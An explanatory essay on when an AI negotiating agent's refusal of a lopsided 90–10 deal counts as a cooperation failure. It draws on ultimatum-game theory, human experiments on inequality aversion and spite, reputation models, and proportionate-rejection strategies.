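# When an AI agent's refusal of a lopsided deal is a cooperation failure

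## What is a lopsided deal, and what would make refusing one a failure?

A lopsided deal gives one side most of the available gains but leaves the other at least slightly better off than it would be with no deal. For example, two AI agents (programs that negotiate for people or companies) can sign a contract worth 100. One agent, the proposer, offers the other 10 and wants to keep 90. The other agent refuses, so both sides get nothing.

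In a test of AI negotiators, refusing the 90–10 offer seems to deserve a low score, because it leaves the agent's side with 0 instead of 10 and the other side with 0 instead of 90. It looks like a cooperation failure, meaning a choice or outcome that loses gains the parties could have secured together. But the term covers several different complaints, and only one of them applies to this refusal in all circumstances.

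### Surplus, outside options and principals

A party's outside option is what it gets if the negotiation produces no deal. In the 90–10 example both outside options are 0. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark in which language models negotiate scenarios adapted from business-school courses, write the outside option of party i as bᵢ and its payoff from a deal as uᵢ, so that its gain from the deal is uᵢ − bᵢ. The surplus is the sum of the gains:

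(u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂) = (90 − 0) + (10 − 0) = 100

The proposer takes nine tenths of this and the agent one tenth.

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would still prefer to its outside option. In the simplest case, it would accept anything better than the outside option, which here means anything above 0. Zhu and colleagues point out that a party with nothing to gain either way may sensibly walk away because of risk, effort or reputation, and these same factors can outweigh a small gain. If the agent's side would have to spend 12 on administering the contract, an offer of 10 is a loss. In the 90–10 offer, the 10 is what remains after accounting for all such factors.

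Signing at 90–10 is a Pareto improvement over not signing, meaning it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The same is true of signing at 50–50 or 99–1. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier when no Pareto improvement over it is possible. Every division of the full 100 is on the frontier, because one side can get more only if the other gets less. The impasse, where each side gets 0, is not on the frontier, because any of these deals would improve on it.

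The 10 belongs to the agent's principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts. The principal gains or loses by the agent's decision whether to sign.

### The ultimatum game and its textbook solution

Economists know this situation as the ultimatum game, an experiment they have run since the early 1980s. A proposer offers a division of a fixed sum, and a responder, who cannot make a counteroffer, either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) describes the responder's strategy as a threshold: the responder refuses every offer below it and accepts the rest.

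Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the move before it. Suppose offers come in whole units from 0 to 100.

1. The responder moves last. Faced with an offer of x, it gets x by accepting and 0 by refusing. If it cares only about this payoff, it accepts whenever x is 1 or more. At x = 0 it is indifferent, and the usual assumption is that it refuses.
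2. The proposer can work this out. An offer of 50 leaves it with 50, an offer of 10 leaves it with 90, and an offer of 1 leaves it with 99. An offer of 0 leaves it with nothing. So it offers 1.

The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium: neither player could do better by changing its own strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The last condition matters a good deal. Imagine a responder with a threshold of 50 and a proposer who offers 50. Neither gains by changing course alone, since a lower offer would get the proposer nothing and a lower threshold would get the responder nothing extra. That makes the pair an equilibrium in the weaker sense named after John Nash. Backward induction rules it out all the same, because if an offer of 10 did arrive, the responder would lose 10 by carrying out its threat. In a single encounter with a responder of this kind,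 the threat is empty. (By this standard the 90–10 offer is generous. The proposer gives away nine units more than it needs to.)

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes an experimental condition in which the textbook responder is a program. A language model buying equipment for a film studio names one take-it-or-leave-it price, in steps of $500. The program is the seller, and it follows a fixed and known rule of accepting any price of at least $500 and rejecting a price of $0.

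The solution needs strong assumptions. According to Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, both players must care only about their material payoff, and this must be common knowledge, so that each knows it of the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Human responders often reject positive offers anyway, for reasons economists still debate. For judging an AI agent, the more important limit is that the derivation assumes nothing matters except the payoff in this encounter, so it can't be evidence that nothing else matters in a particular negotiation.

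### Four meanings of "cooperation failure"

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a failure to cooperate as "a Pareto-inefficient outcome". Hammond and colleagues similarly use "conflict" for any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash. Refusing the 90–10 offer leads to a failure in this sense, whatever the agent's reasons, because both sides could have had more than 0.

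This definition classifies outcomes. It doesn't establish who is to blame for an impasse, which takes two agents to produce. If the responder would have signed for 30, the proposer could have had 70 but lost it by insisting on 90. The definition also doesn't depend on how the parties divide the money, so a signed contract at 99–1 counts as a complete success.

**A poor choice for the agent's own side.** *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) separates two perspectives on a cooperation problem. A social planner wants good results for the whole population, while an individual participant wants to achieve its own goals among others who have theirs. The planner would object to a refusal that loses mutual gains. From the individual's perspective, a refusal is a failure if the agent could have done better for its principal, given what it knew.

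If the two meet only once and refusing has no other effects, the principal loses 10 by the refusal and the agent chose badly. But suppose the same proposer will return next month and offer 30 after a refusal or 10 after an acceptance. Refusing now and accepting later then earns 30, compared with 20 for accepting both times. The transcript of the first meeting would be the same whether or not the proposer was going to return, so it isn't enough to tell whether the agent chose well.

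A cooperation failure can be **a breach of fair dealing**, meaning that somebody broke a norm. Who broke it depends on which norm applies. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm as a combination of compliant behaviour, a test for detecting deviations, and a punishment that follows a deviation. Suppose a group of negotiators has a norm of roughly equal splits and punishes anything far from that by refusing. Then the proposer broke the norm by asking for 90, and the agent upheld it by refusing. If the norm is instead to sign whatever leaves both sides better off, the proposer did nothing wrong and the agent broke the norm by refusing.

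An impasse is a worse outcome than a 90–10 split, even though the split is unfair. Stastny and colleagues compare outcomes using welfare functions, which are formulas that score a result for the group as a whole. Three common ones are the sum of the payoffs, the smaller of the two payoffs, and their product. A 90–10 split scores 100, 10 and 900 on these. An equal split scores 100, 50 and 2,500, so it ties on the sum and does better on the other two. The impasse scores 0 on all three, and it would score below the 90–10 split on any formula that goes up whenever both parties gain. A fairness defence of the refusal therefore has to rest on the rule behind it, and on the claim that having such a rule makes 90–10 offers rarer.

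Refusing a lopsided deal can be a failure if the refusal comes from a policy that makes agreement less likely in general. An agent that negotiates thousands of times has something like a standing rule, so we can judge the rule rather than any single use of it. Stastny and colleagues consider principals who train their agents separately before the agents deal with one another. Each agent's rule may be reasonable, and the combination may still fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that AI systems that assist people could fail to cooperate in this way if several efficient agreements exist and the systems do not settle on the same one. For the same reason, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) defines compatibility for a pair of agents playing together, not for one agent alone.

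It is hard to judge how good an agent's rule is from a refusal, as a made-up example shows. The agent meets 100 proposers, half of whom offer 50 and half of whom offer 10.

- If the agent accepts everything, it gets 100 agreements and an average of 30 per encounter.
- If it refuses everything below 40, and the proposers take no notice, it gets 50 agreements and an average of 25. The rule is worse on both counts.
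- If the stingy half find out about the rule and raise their offers to 40, the agent gets 100 agreements and an average of 45.

The agent follows the same rule in the last two cases, but the proposers respond to it differently. An agent that accepts everything is also vulnerable, because proposers who learn this have every reason to offer 1. Stastny and colleagues call this a fundamental tradeoff between exploitability and the robustness of cooperation. They designed more flexible agents that can switch between norms, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

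### Changing one number

So far, we have assumed that the agent's side has no alternative to this deal. Now suppose that another buyer has promised it 25, with everything else unchanged.

| | Outside option 0 | Outside option 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff if it accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Agent's payoff if it refuses | 0 | 25 |
| Gain from accepting | 10 | −15 |
| Surplus the contract creates | 100 | 75 |
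| Lowest whole-number offer worth accepting | 1 | 26 |

The refusal is now correct. Accepting would have left the agent's principal 15 worse off, so refusing gave up no mutual gain. A lopsided deal leaves the weaker side at least a little better off than no deal, so this offer wasn't one. A textbook self-interested responder would have refused it too.

However, the contract still creates a surplus of 75. If the proposer had offered 26, it would have kept 74, and both sides would have beaten their outside options. The impasse is therefore off the Pareto frontier and counts as a cooperation failure under the outcome-based definition, but the agent that refused didn't cause it. An automatic labeling rule that blames whoever turned down the last offer would blame the wrong agent.

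*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives an example of this with three parties. The same language model played three representatives, each instructed to do the best for its own group, and a plan needed all three votes to pass. In one game, a failed vote gave the first group 41 points and the other two 42 each. The second group's representative asked for a plan that would have given the groups 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative, the only one who could put a plan to the vote, proposed one that gave them 77, 33 and 71 instead. The second voted no, so the groups got 41, 42 and 42. Someone who saw only the votes would conclude that the second representative had blocked a deal, and would miss that it had asked for one that was better for all three groups than no deal.

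In the final experiment's 60 games, each run with two versions of the proposer, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group. On the other 83, the representative whose group would have lost always voted no. This is a small study by a single author, and its conditions made the voters' task easier. They saw their own payoff next to the fallback, and Ali had picked a model that rejected every losing offer in a preliminary screen. The result is evidence that a model can apply the rule when given the numbers, but it doesn't show that a model can do so in open-ended haggling.

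In some negotiations, no division is good enough for both sides. If the proposer could get 60 elsewhere and the agent could get 50, any split of a contract worth 100 would leave at least one of them worse off than with no deal, so walking away is the only sensible result. Some negotiation tests account for this. Zhu and colleagues screened models with a scenario of this type and required them to walk away reliably, and *TERMS-Bench* (2026) separates episodes where a deal is feasible from those where none is.

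In practice, outside options are usually private, as they are in Zhu and colleagues' scenarios. A refusal looks the same whether the agent's outside option is worth 0 or 25, both to a proposer who believes the agent has nothing to fall back on and to an evaluator who has only the transcript.

### Where the dispute lies

If the agent's outside option is known to be 25, hardly anyone would call its refusal of 10 a failure. The dispute is about cases where the outside option is 0 and the 10 would be a gain, but the agent still refuses. One defence is deterrence, where the agent gives up 10 now so that this proposer, or others who hear of the refusal, will offer more in future. Another is that the agent refused on behalf of its principal, who may have told it to sign nothing below 30 or may have interests that the price of one contract doesn't capture. The agent may also have been bargaining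 hard, which is possible only if a refusal need not end the talks, as it does in the ultimatum game. If it saw a one-half chance of a second offer of 40, refusing was worth 20 on average, compared with a certain 10, but half the time such a gamble leaves both sides with nothing.

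## What does rejecting an unfair offer reveal about the one who rejects it?

Deterrence, a principal's instructions and hard bargaining can all give an agent something to gain by refusing a lopsided deal. People refuse such deals even in one-off ultimatum games between anonymous strangers, where none of those reasons applies. In experiments, people who share equally and people who share nothing turn down unequal offers at much the same rate. These results don't support the simple explanation, long the usual one, that responders give up money to uphold a norm of fair sharing. If it were right, an agent that refused the 90–10 offer in similar conditions would be showing a disposition to cooperate, and a test that marked it down would be penalizing cooperation.

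### How often people refuse

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982), Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had proposers divide sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. The 21 proposers offered 37% on average, and seven offered half. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. The participants played again a week later. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer then fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

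*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. That rejection rate is a poor guide to how often responders would reject a 90–10 split, because the average offer was four times as generous. A later survey, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, but that acceptance falls towards zero quite quickly once offers drop below 20%. So a proposer who offered these responders a 90–10 split would usually have earned nothing. Proposers who offered about 40% or half earned the most.

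The median sum in the pooled results was only $10, though, so refusing a 10% offer cost a dollar. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates fall as the sum grows, so these figures probably overstate how many people would refuse 10% of a large contract.

### A model in which people dislike unequal payoffs

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of inequality aversion, which remains the standard way to make sense of such refusals. A person i who gets xᵢ while the other person j gets xⱼ has the utility

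Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The number α measures how much being behind bothers her, and β measures how much being ahead bothers her. Only one term can apply at a time.

If the responder accepts the 90–10 offer, she gets 10 and is 80 behind the proposer, so her utility is 10 − 80α. If she refuses, both get 0 and her utility is 0. She therefore refuses when α is greater than 10/80, or 0.125. Even a mild dislike of being behind is enough for her to refuse, since each unit by which she trails the proposer only has to bother her just over an eighth as much as losing a unit of her own.

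The same calculation works for any offer x below 50. She is 100 − 2x behind, and she accepts when x is at least 100α/(1 + 2α). Her threshold is 25 when α is 0.5 and about 33 when α is 1. It never passes 50, however large α gets, so she never refuses an equal split.

Now let the same person divide the money herself, in a dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. If she gives away g, she keeps 100 − g and is 100 − 2g ahead. Giving one more unit costs her 1 and cuts her lead by 2, so it is worth doing only when 2β is greater than 1. In the model she gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. (Real people often give something in between.)

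A person with a high α and a β of 0 will turn down 90–10 as a responder and keep all 100 as a dictator, since her refusals depend on α and her giving on β. In Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's version of the model, the dislike of being behind that α measures is equivalent to spite, which means putting a negative weight on what the other person gets.

### When refusing costs the proposer nothing

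In the impunity game, the responder can refuse her own share, but the proposer keeps his regardless. Refusing 10 leaves her 90 behind him instead of 80, so her utility is −90α, compared with 10 − 80α if she accepts. Accepting is better by 10 + 10α for any α. Nobody with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would refuse, and neither would anyone who wanted to punish the proposer, since refusing does him no harm.

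Experimenters have found different refusal rates in the impunity game. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found in 1995 that responders hardly ever refused. But in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues report that 30 to 40% of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. Responders refused at a similar rate in a private version of the impunity game, where they couldn't show the proposer their anger by refusing. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, a brain-imaging experiment with 15 participants, responders refused about 45% of unfair offers.

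*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 156 students in Utrecht. Each played 48 ultimatum and impunity games with changing partners. The proposer could offer only 50–50 or 80–20 and didn't know which game it was, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game, yet they reported being angrier in the impunity game. If anger simply overrode self-interest, they should have refused more often there.

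Yamagishi's group had suggested that Bolton and Zwick saw so few refusals because their instructions avoided the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used those words and still saw few. They suspect the earlier methods, such as preset offers, which might make a responder doubt that her choice affects a real proposer. That's a fair worry, since someone with such doubts has less reason to treat the two games differently. But the Utrecht students switched back and forth between the games, which may have made the difference unusually easy to notice.

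A rate of 6.5% still means that some people throw away their own share when doing so changes nothing for the other side. When they refuse a 90–10 split, their refusal may have little to do with its effect on the proposer. Yamagishi and colleagues think that anger works as a commitment device, which makes people behave consistently and over time earns them a reputation for it. That reputation may be worth something, but in a private impunity game the refusal itself only loses them their share.

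The inequality model also leaves out why an offer is low. Suppose the proposer could choose only between 90–10 and 100–0. In the model, the responder makes the same decision about 90–10 as before, because the payoffs from accepting and refusing it haven't changed. But a responder who reciprocates, returning kindness for kindness and harm for unkindness, has less reason to refuse, because the proposer picked the kinder option. Buskens and colleagues tentatively favour reciprocity, because their responders' anger seems to have lingered after a refusal left both players with nothing. If the responders had only wanted equal payoffs, that anger should have faded. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite a finding that also fits reciprocity, that people are less likely to reject an offer that beats what they would have offered themselves. But bad intentions can't explain every refusal, since some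 people reject unequal splits that nobody intended. Ohmura and Yamagishi investigated this behaviour with 46 students in Japan in *Why Do People Reject Unintended Inequity?* (2005).

### Are the people who refuse more cooperative elsewhere?

Refusals were important evidence for strong reciprocity, a theory of how human cooperation evolved. On this theory, a single preference for fairness leads people both to reward fair treatment and to punish unfair treatment at their own expense. If so, the people who refuse unfair offers should also be the ones who share and return favours.

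Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, tested whether people who refuse unfair offers also behave generously in other games. Besides the ultimatum and dictator games, they used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and the trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. They found no correlation between refusing unfair offers and generosity in the other games. Based partly on what participants said afterwards, they concluded that people refuse so that no one else can put them in an inferior position.

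A correlation of zero could mean that refusing has nothing to do with generosity. It could also mean that two opposite kinds of people refuse and cancel each other out. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found the second pattern in two large samples, one of 754 adults representative of a city's population and one of 623 university students. Each participant divided €20 as a dictator, and also said in advance which ultimatum offers they would accept. (One of the possible offers was €18 for the proposer and €2 for the responder, which is the 90–10 offer in miniature.)

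The researchers then looked at the strictest responders, who rejected anything less than an equal split. They made up 45% of the city sample and 19% of the students. About 70% of them had given half as dictators, but 17% of the strict responders in the city and 15% of the strict students had given nothing. This last group was being spiteful, because they gave up money to stop another person from getting more, whereas a selfish responder would accept any positive amount.

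Willingness to reject unfair offers was high among people who gave either half or nothing in the dictator game, and lower among those in between. A study that tests only for a straight-line relationship can easily miss this U shape.

Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, later came to a similar view with 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs. They added a game in which an observer watches a dictator divide money with a stranger and can pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. The observer hasn't lost anything, so her decision to punish shouldn't come from spite towards someone who got the better of her. The table gives each group's average generosity across seven other games, in standard deviations from the sample mean. The bottom-right figure is calculated from the averages reported for the larger groups.

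| | Paid to punish a dictator who was unfair to a stranger | Did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at least one unfair ultimatum offer | +0.35 (144 people) | −0.33 (119 people) |
| Rejected none | +0.53 (61 people) | −0.29 (129 people) |

The averages differ greatly between columns but hardly at all between rows. Overall, people who rejected unfair offers averaged +0.04 and those who accepted them all averaged −0.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most generous group in the table accepted every unfair offer they received and paid to punish unfairness towards others, but their lead over people who also paid to punish but rejected unfair offers could be due to chance too.

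In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) recruited adults who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory and found that they punished unfair offers no more often than a comparison group. People who described themselves as altruistic did punish more, but the extraordinary altruists and the comparison group had described themselves as similarly altruistic.

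### The case for norm enforcement

Considerable evidence still supports the view that rejection is norm enforcement. Most of the strict responders in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' samples shared equally when they had all the power. Buskens and colleagues also found the link that Yamagishi's group had missed in 2012. They sorted responders with a separate test of how people divide money between themselves and another person. Responders who gave real weight to the other person's payoff rejected 46% of unfair ultimatum offers, while the more self-interested ones rejected 27%.

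The two results may be compatible. The test used in Utrecht can also classify people as competitive, meaning that they care about coming out ahead, but no responder in that sample was classified that way. With few or no spiteful people present, only one arm of the U is left, and generosity and rejection go together. A sample with more spiteful people could show no correlation at all. This is a guess, since the samples also differ in other ways, but it fits what Brañas-Garza and colleagues found.

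Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe offer a compromise. They add to the inequality model a moral concern, κ, which is the weight a person puts on what she would get if everyone acted as she does. Take a responder who offers others at least as much as she demands for herself. She would always reach a deal with a copy of herself, so the moral term comes out the same whether or not she accepts the 10. But the weight on her own money shrinks to 1 − κ, and she now refuses the 90–10 offer when

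α > (1 − κ) / 8

With κ at 0 this is the old threshold of 0.125, and with κ at 0.6 it drops to 0.05. If α is 0 she accepts, however moral she is, so any refusal in this model requires some spite, though morality reduces the amount needed. Morality also limits what she demands, because if she demands more than she would offer, she gets nothing when she meets her own copy. The model can accommodate both of Brañas-Garza and colleagues' groups, with fair punishers having a little spite and a lot of moral concern, and unfair ones having a lot of spite. It doesn't prove that fair-minded people are secretly spiteful, since the result depends on how the model represents fairness.

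Another defence of rejection doesn't depend on the responder's motive. A proposer who expects a 90–10 offer to fail has a reason to offer more, whether the responder would refuse out of principle or spite. This holds in the ultimatum game, where the only way to provoke a refusal is to make an offer the responder dislikes. But in group experiments where people can pay to punish one another, some participants punish those who cooperated, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn that such spiteful punishment can escalate conflict and wreck cooperation. The motive therefore helps predict how the responder will behave in other games.

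### What counts as unfair depends on where you are

Most of these participants were students or city dwellers in rich countries. Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who grow their own food in the Peruvian Amazon, and the 21 participants offered 26% on average. In another experiment, 11 participants in Japan offered 51% on average. In 2001, Henrich and colleagues compared 15 societies and again found substantial differences.

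Customs of sharing also differ between these societies. According to *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025), the Machiguenga cooperate mainly within the family, while the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, have strong norms of sharing a catch equally. Where nobody expects strangers to share, a proposer who offers a quarter may not have broken any rule, so a responder who accepts may have had none to enforce.

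*Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* notes that some populations even reject offers of more than half. The inequality model can hardly explain this. A responder who accepts 90 while the proposer keeps 10 has a utility of 90 − 80β. She would refuse only if β were above 1.125, meaning that being one unit ahead bothered her more than losing a unit. A local rule seems a more likely explanation. For example, if accepting a large gift puts someone in the giver's debt, refusing it makes sense.

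National culture doesn't explain all the variation. Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional differences in how responders behaved but not in what proposers offered, and with one exception, standard measures of cultural values didn't explain those differences. Most cross-country comparisons also use only one city per country. One such comparison found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse.

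Norms can also shift within one laboratory. Experimenters usually hand over the money as a windfall, which makes half look like the natural share. When Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles instead, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. The splits moved to roughly two thirds for the proposer, and equal splits almost disappeared. If the proposer in the 90–10 example had put up nine tenths of the investment, many people would see nothing wrong with the offer, and a refusal would need another explanation.

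### How far one refusal should change an evaluator's mind

In the Tokyo data, 205 of the 453 participants (45%) paid to punish unfairness towards a stranger. Among the 263 who had rejected an unfair offer, 144 (55%) did. Rejecting an unfair offer is therefore weak evidence that someone would stand up for a stranger, and it gives practically no information about how generous they are on average. Accepting is also weak evidence that they wouldn't, since 32% of those who accepted every unfair offer still paid to punish on a stranger's behalf.

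In the samples from Spain, fair and unfair dictators were also about equally likely to hold out for half, so holding out barely helps to tell one from the other. Most of the people who held out for half were fair-minded because the samples contained many more people who shared equally than people who gave nothing. An evaluator who meets a new kind of negotiator, such as a language model, doesn't know the proportion of fair to unfair ones and can't take it from a survey of humans.

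A single refusal of a 90–10 split shows that the responder wasn't simply maximising its own payoff in that encounter, if it understood the game and had nothing else to gain. To find out more, an evaluator has to observe the same agent in other positions. Letting it divide 100 with someone who can't refuse would distinguish fairness from spite, and putting it in an impunity game would show whether it still refuses when the proposer loses nothing.

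## When does refusing a bad offer deter worse offers later?

A refusal can change what proposers offer next even if it reveals little about the responder's character, and the deterrence defence relies on this. Whether giving up 10 today is worthwhile depends on how likely the refusal is to work and how many offers remain.

### The price of a refusal

Suppose the agent refuses once. With probability q, the refusal raises every later offer from 10 to 40. Otherwise later offers stay at 10, and the agent goes back to accepting them. After each round, another round follows with probability δ.

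1. Refusing costs 10 now.
2. A second round happens with probability δ, a third with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ).
3. In each later round, the refusal brings in an extra 30 with probability q, or 30q on average.

The refusal therefore pays when

30qδ/(1 − δ) > 10, or equivalently δ > 1/(1 + 3q).

If the refusal is certain to work (q = 1), δ must exceed 0.25, or an average of a third of a further round. If it works one time in ten (q = 0.1), δ must exceed about 0.77, or an average of about three and a third further rounds, and if it never works (q = 0), no number of rounds is enough.

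Here q measures the difference that the refusal makes. If the proposer was going to raise its offer next month anyway, the increase doesn't count toward q. But accepting may lead the proposer to offer even less later, and then refusing is worth more than the formula implies.

The inequality counts only the agent's payoffs. The extra 30 in each improved round comes out of the proposer's share, so refusing lowers the sum of the two payoffs by 100, and later rounds don't recover the loss. A test that scores agents by total surplus will therefore penalize every deterrent refusal, including those that leave the agent's principal better off. The smaller of the two payoffs falls by 10 now and rises by 30 in each improved round, so by that measure refusing is worthwhile under the same condition as for the agent. The product of the payoffs falls by 900 now and rises by 1,500 in each improved round,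 so by that measure refusing is worthwhile if δ exceeds 0.375 when q is 1.

### What strangers know about the agent

Refusing a bad offer can also deter worse offers from strangers, provided they know something about how the agent has behaved. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models a population whose members act as both proposer and responder with changing partners. Higher-earning strategies spread through imitation or inheritance.

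The simplest version allows only a low offer and a high one, say 10 and 40. Three strategies matter. A textbook player offers 10 and accepts 10. A fair player offers 40 and refuses 10. A soft player offers 40 but would accept 10.

If players know nothing about one another's past, the textbook strategy takes over. In a population of fair players, a soft player who would accept 10 does as well as everyone else, because nobody offers 10. Soft players can therefore multiply by chance. Once there are enough of them, offering 10 earns more than offering 40, and low offers replace fair ones.

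If proposers sometimes find out who would take less, soft players get slightly worse offers than fair players. Soft players then become less common and no longer allow low offers to spread. Either the textbook strategy or the fair one can win, depending on the starting mix. If generous proposers cut their offers by an average of 10 to players who would accept less, textbook players beat fair players only if they start out as more than 70% of the two groups combined.

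Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any threshold. A fraction w of the population heard about each accepted deal. Proposers offered their usual amount or the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller, and occasionally offered slightly less. When w was 0, offers and thresholds ended up near zero. As w rose, they moved close to an even split, without the same two players needing to meet twice.

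The result in this simulation depends on news of acceptances. An agent that accepts a 90–10 split exposes itself to more offers of 10 from everyone who hears about it, and refusing gives them no acceptance to hear about. So an evaluator needs to know whether future counterparties can see the deals an agent signs, as well as whether they can see its refusals.

The even split also depends on Nowak and colleagues allowing only strategies in which a player demands no more as a responder than it would keep as a proposer. They report that without this limit, responders end up with almost everything if proposers know each responder's threshold exactly. Reputation rewards an agent for holding out regardless of how much it demands, so the argument that defends refusing 10 to get 40 later would also defend refusing 50 to get 90.

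Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, conclude that a good explanation of refusal needs some way for being a refuser to bring a benefit, as it does in Nowak and colleagues' model. They rebuilt two models in which refusal can spread without such a benefit. Both rely on the fact that a responder who refuses 10 loses 10, while the proposer loses far more, so evolution should eliminate stingy offers faster than refusals. They found that the models produced generous offers mainly because of how they introduced new strategies. One model drew them at random from the whole range, so the newcomers averaged an even split and kept raising offers and thresholds across the population. When new strategies stayed close to the old ones, offers and thresholds were lower. Models of this type also predict that thresholds near zero should be the most common, which isn't what experimenters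 find.

People demand more when later proposers can see which offers they have rejected. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism* (2003), had responders play ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, each with a new proposer. In one of two conditions, proposers could see the responder's past rejections. Each round, the responder named the smallest amount she would accept. This minimum averaged about 3 units when the record was hidden and more than 4 when it was visible, and it jumped as soon as the condition changed. Of the 94 responders, 82% demanded more when proposers could see their record, and the rest demanded about the same. The higher minimums forced proposers to offer more.

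Reputation explains why these responders became choosier about offers of 3 or 4, but an offer of 1 unit out of 10 is below the average acceptance threshold in both conditions.

Fehr and Fischbacher also studied proposers who met a different responder in every round. After a rejection, these proposers raised their next offer by 7% of the total, which would turn an offer of 10 into 17. The next responder received the increase, so the one who had refused gained nothing from it. Even if an agent that refused an offer of 10 received 7 more in every later round, refusing would be worth more than accepting only if δ exceeded 0.59.

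A reputation for accepting low offers is less dangerous than a reputation for giving in to threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, whereas successful bargaining doesn't encourage anyone to harm you. An agent that always accepts 90–10 splits will attract more 90–10 offers, but each one leaves its principal 10 better off than no deal. The principal loses the better offers it might have had, which is the loss the inequality measures.

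### Refusing only some of the time

The responders so far refuse everything below a threshold, which destroys more surplus than deterrence requires. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a gentler rule, under which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than it would have been under a fair one. Suppose the agent thinks 50–50 is fair and the proposer sincerely thinks it deserves more. The agent can accept a deal worth 35 to itself and 48 to the proposer. This doesn't reward the proposer for asking for more, because it would have got 50 from a 50–50 split.

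An ultimatum game doesn't allow such an arrangement, because every signed contract divides the full 100. But the agent can create one on average by accepting low offers at random, as Yudkowsky worked out in *Ultimatum Game* (2016). If 50 is fair, the agent accepts the 90–10 offer with a probability just under 50/90, or about 56%. The proposer's expected payoff is then just under 90 × 50/90 = 50, so it gains nothing by asking for 90. For any offer x below 50, the agent accepts with a probability just under 50/(100 − x). Yudkowsky's example is to raise this fraction to the power 1.01, which gives the following averages.

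| Offer to the agent | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average payoff | Agent's average payoff | Average surplus kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 40 | 83.2% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 83.2 |
| 30 | 71.2% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 55.2% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 55.2 |

An agent that always refuses anything below 50 also makes 50 the proposer's best offer. But a lower offer may still arrive, by mistake or because the proposer has a different idea of what is fair, and certain refusal then loses the whole contract, even if the offer is 49. Proportionate rejection saves the contract 98% of the time at an offer of 49, and still keeps an average of 55 out of 100 at an offer of 10.

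An agent that follows the rule perfectly will accept a 90–10 split on some runs and refuse it on others. Anyone who grades transcripts by counting each refusal as a failure will therefore both pass and fail the same agent on the same offer.

The rule only narrowly deters the 90–10 offer. At an acceptance rate of 55.2%, the proposer loses just 0.3 on average by offering 10 instead of 50. If about one agent in 140 accepts everything, and the proposer can't tell which, the 90–10 offer becomes profitable again. Yudkowsky notes that such pushovers could justify harsher responses. For example, if the other agents accept the 90–10 offer only 40% of the time, the proposer averages 36 against them, and the offer stays unprofitable until more than a quarter of all agents accept everything. Human responders are harsher still and reject most offers this low.

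The rule also assumes that the proposer loses the deal if the agent refuses. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that the agent has to consider the proposer's alternatives. A proposer that can make the same 90–10 offer to someone else loses little from a refusal.

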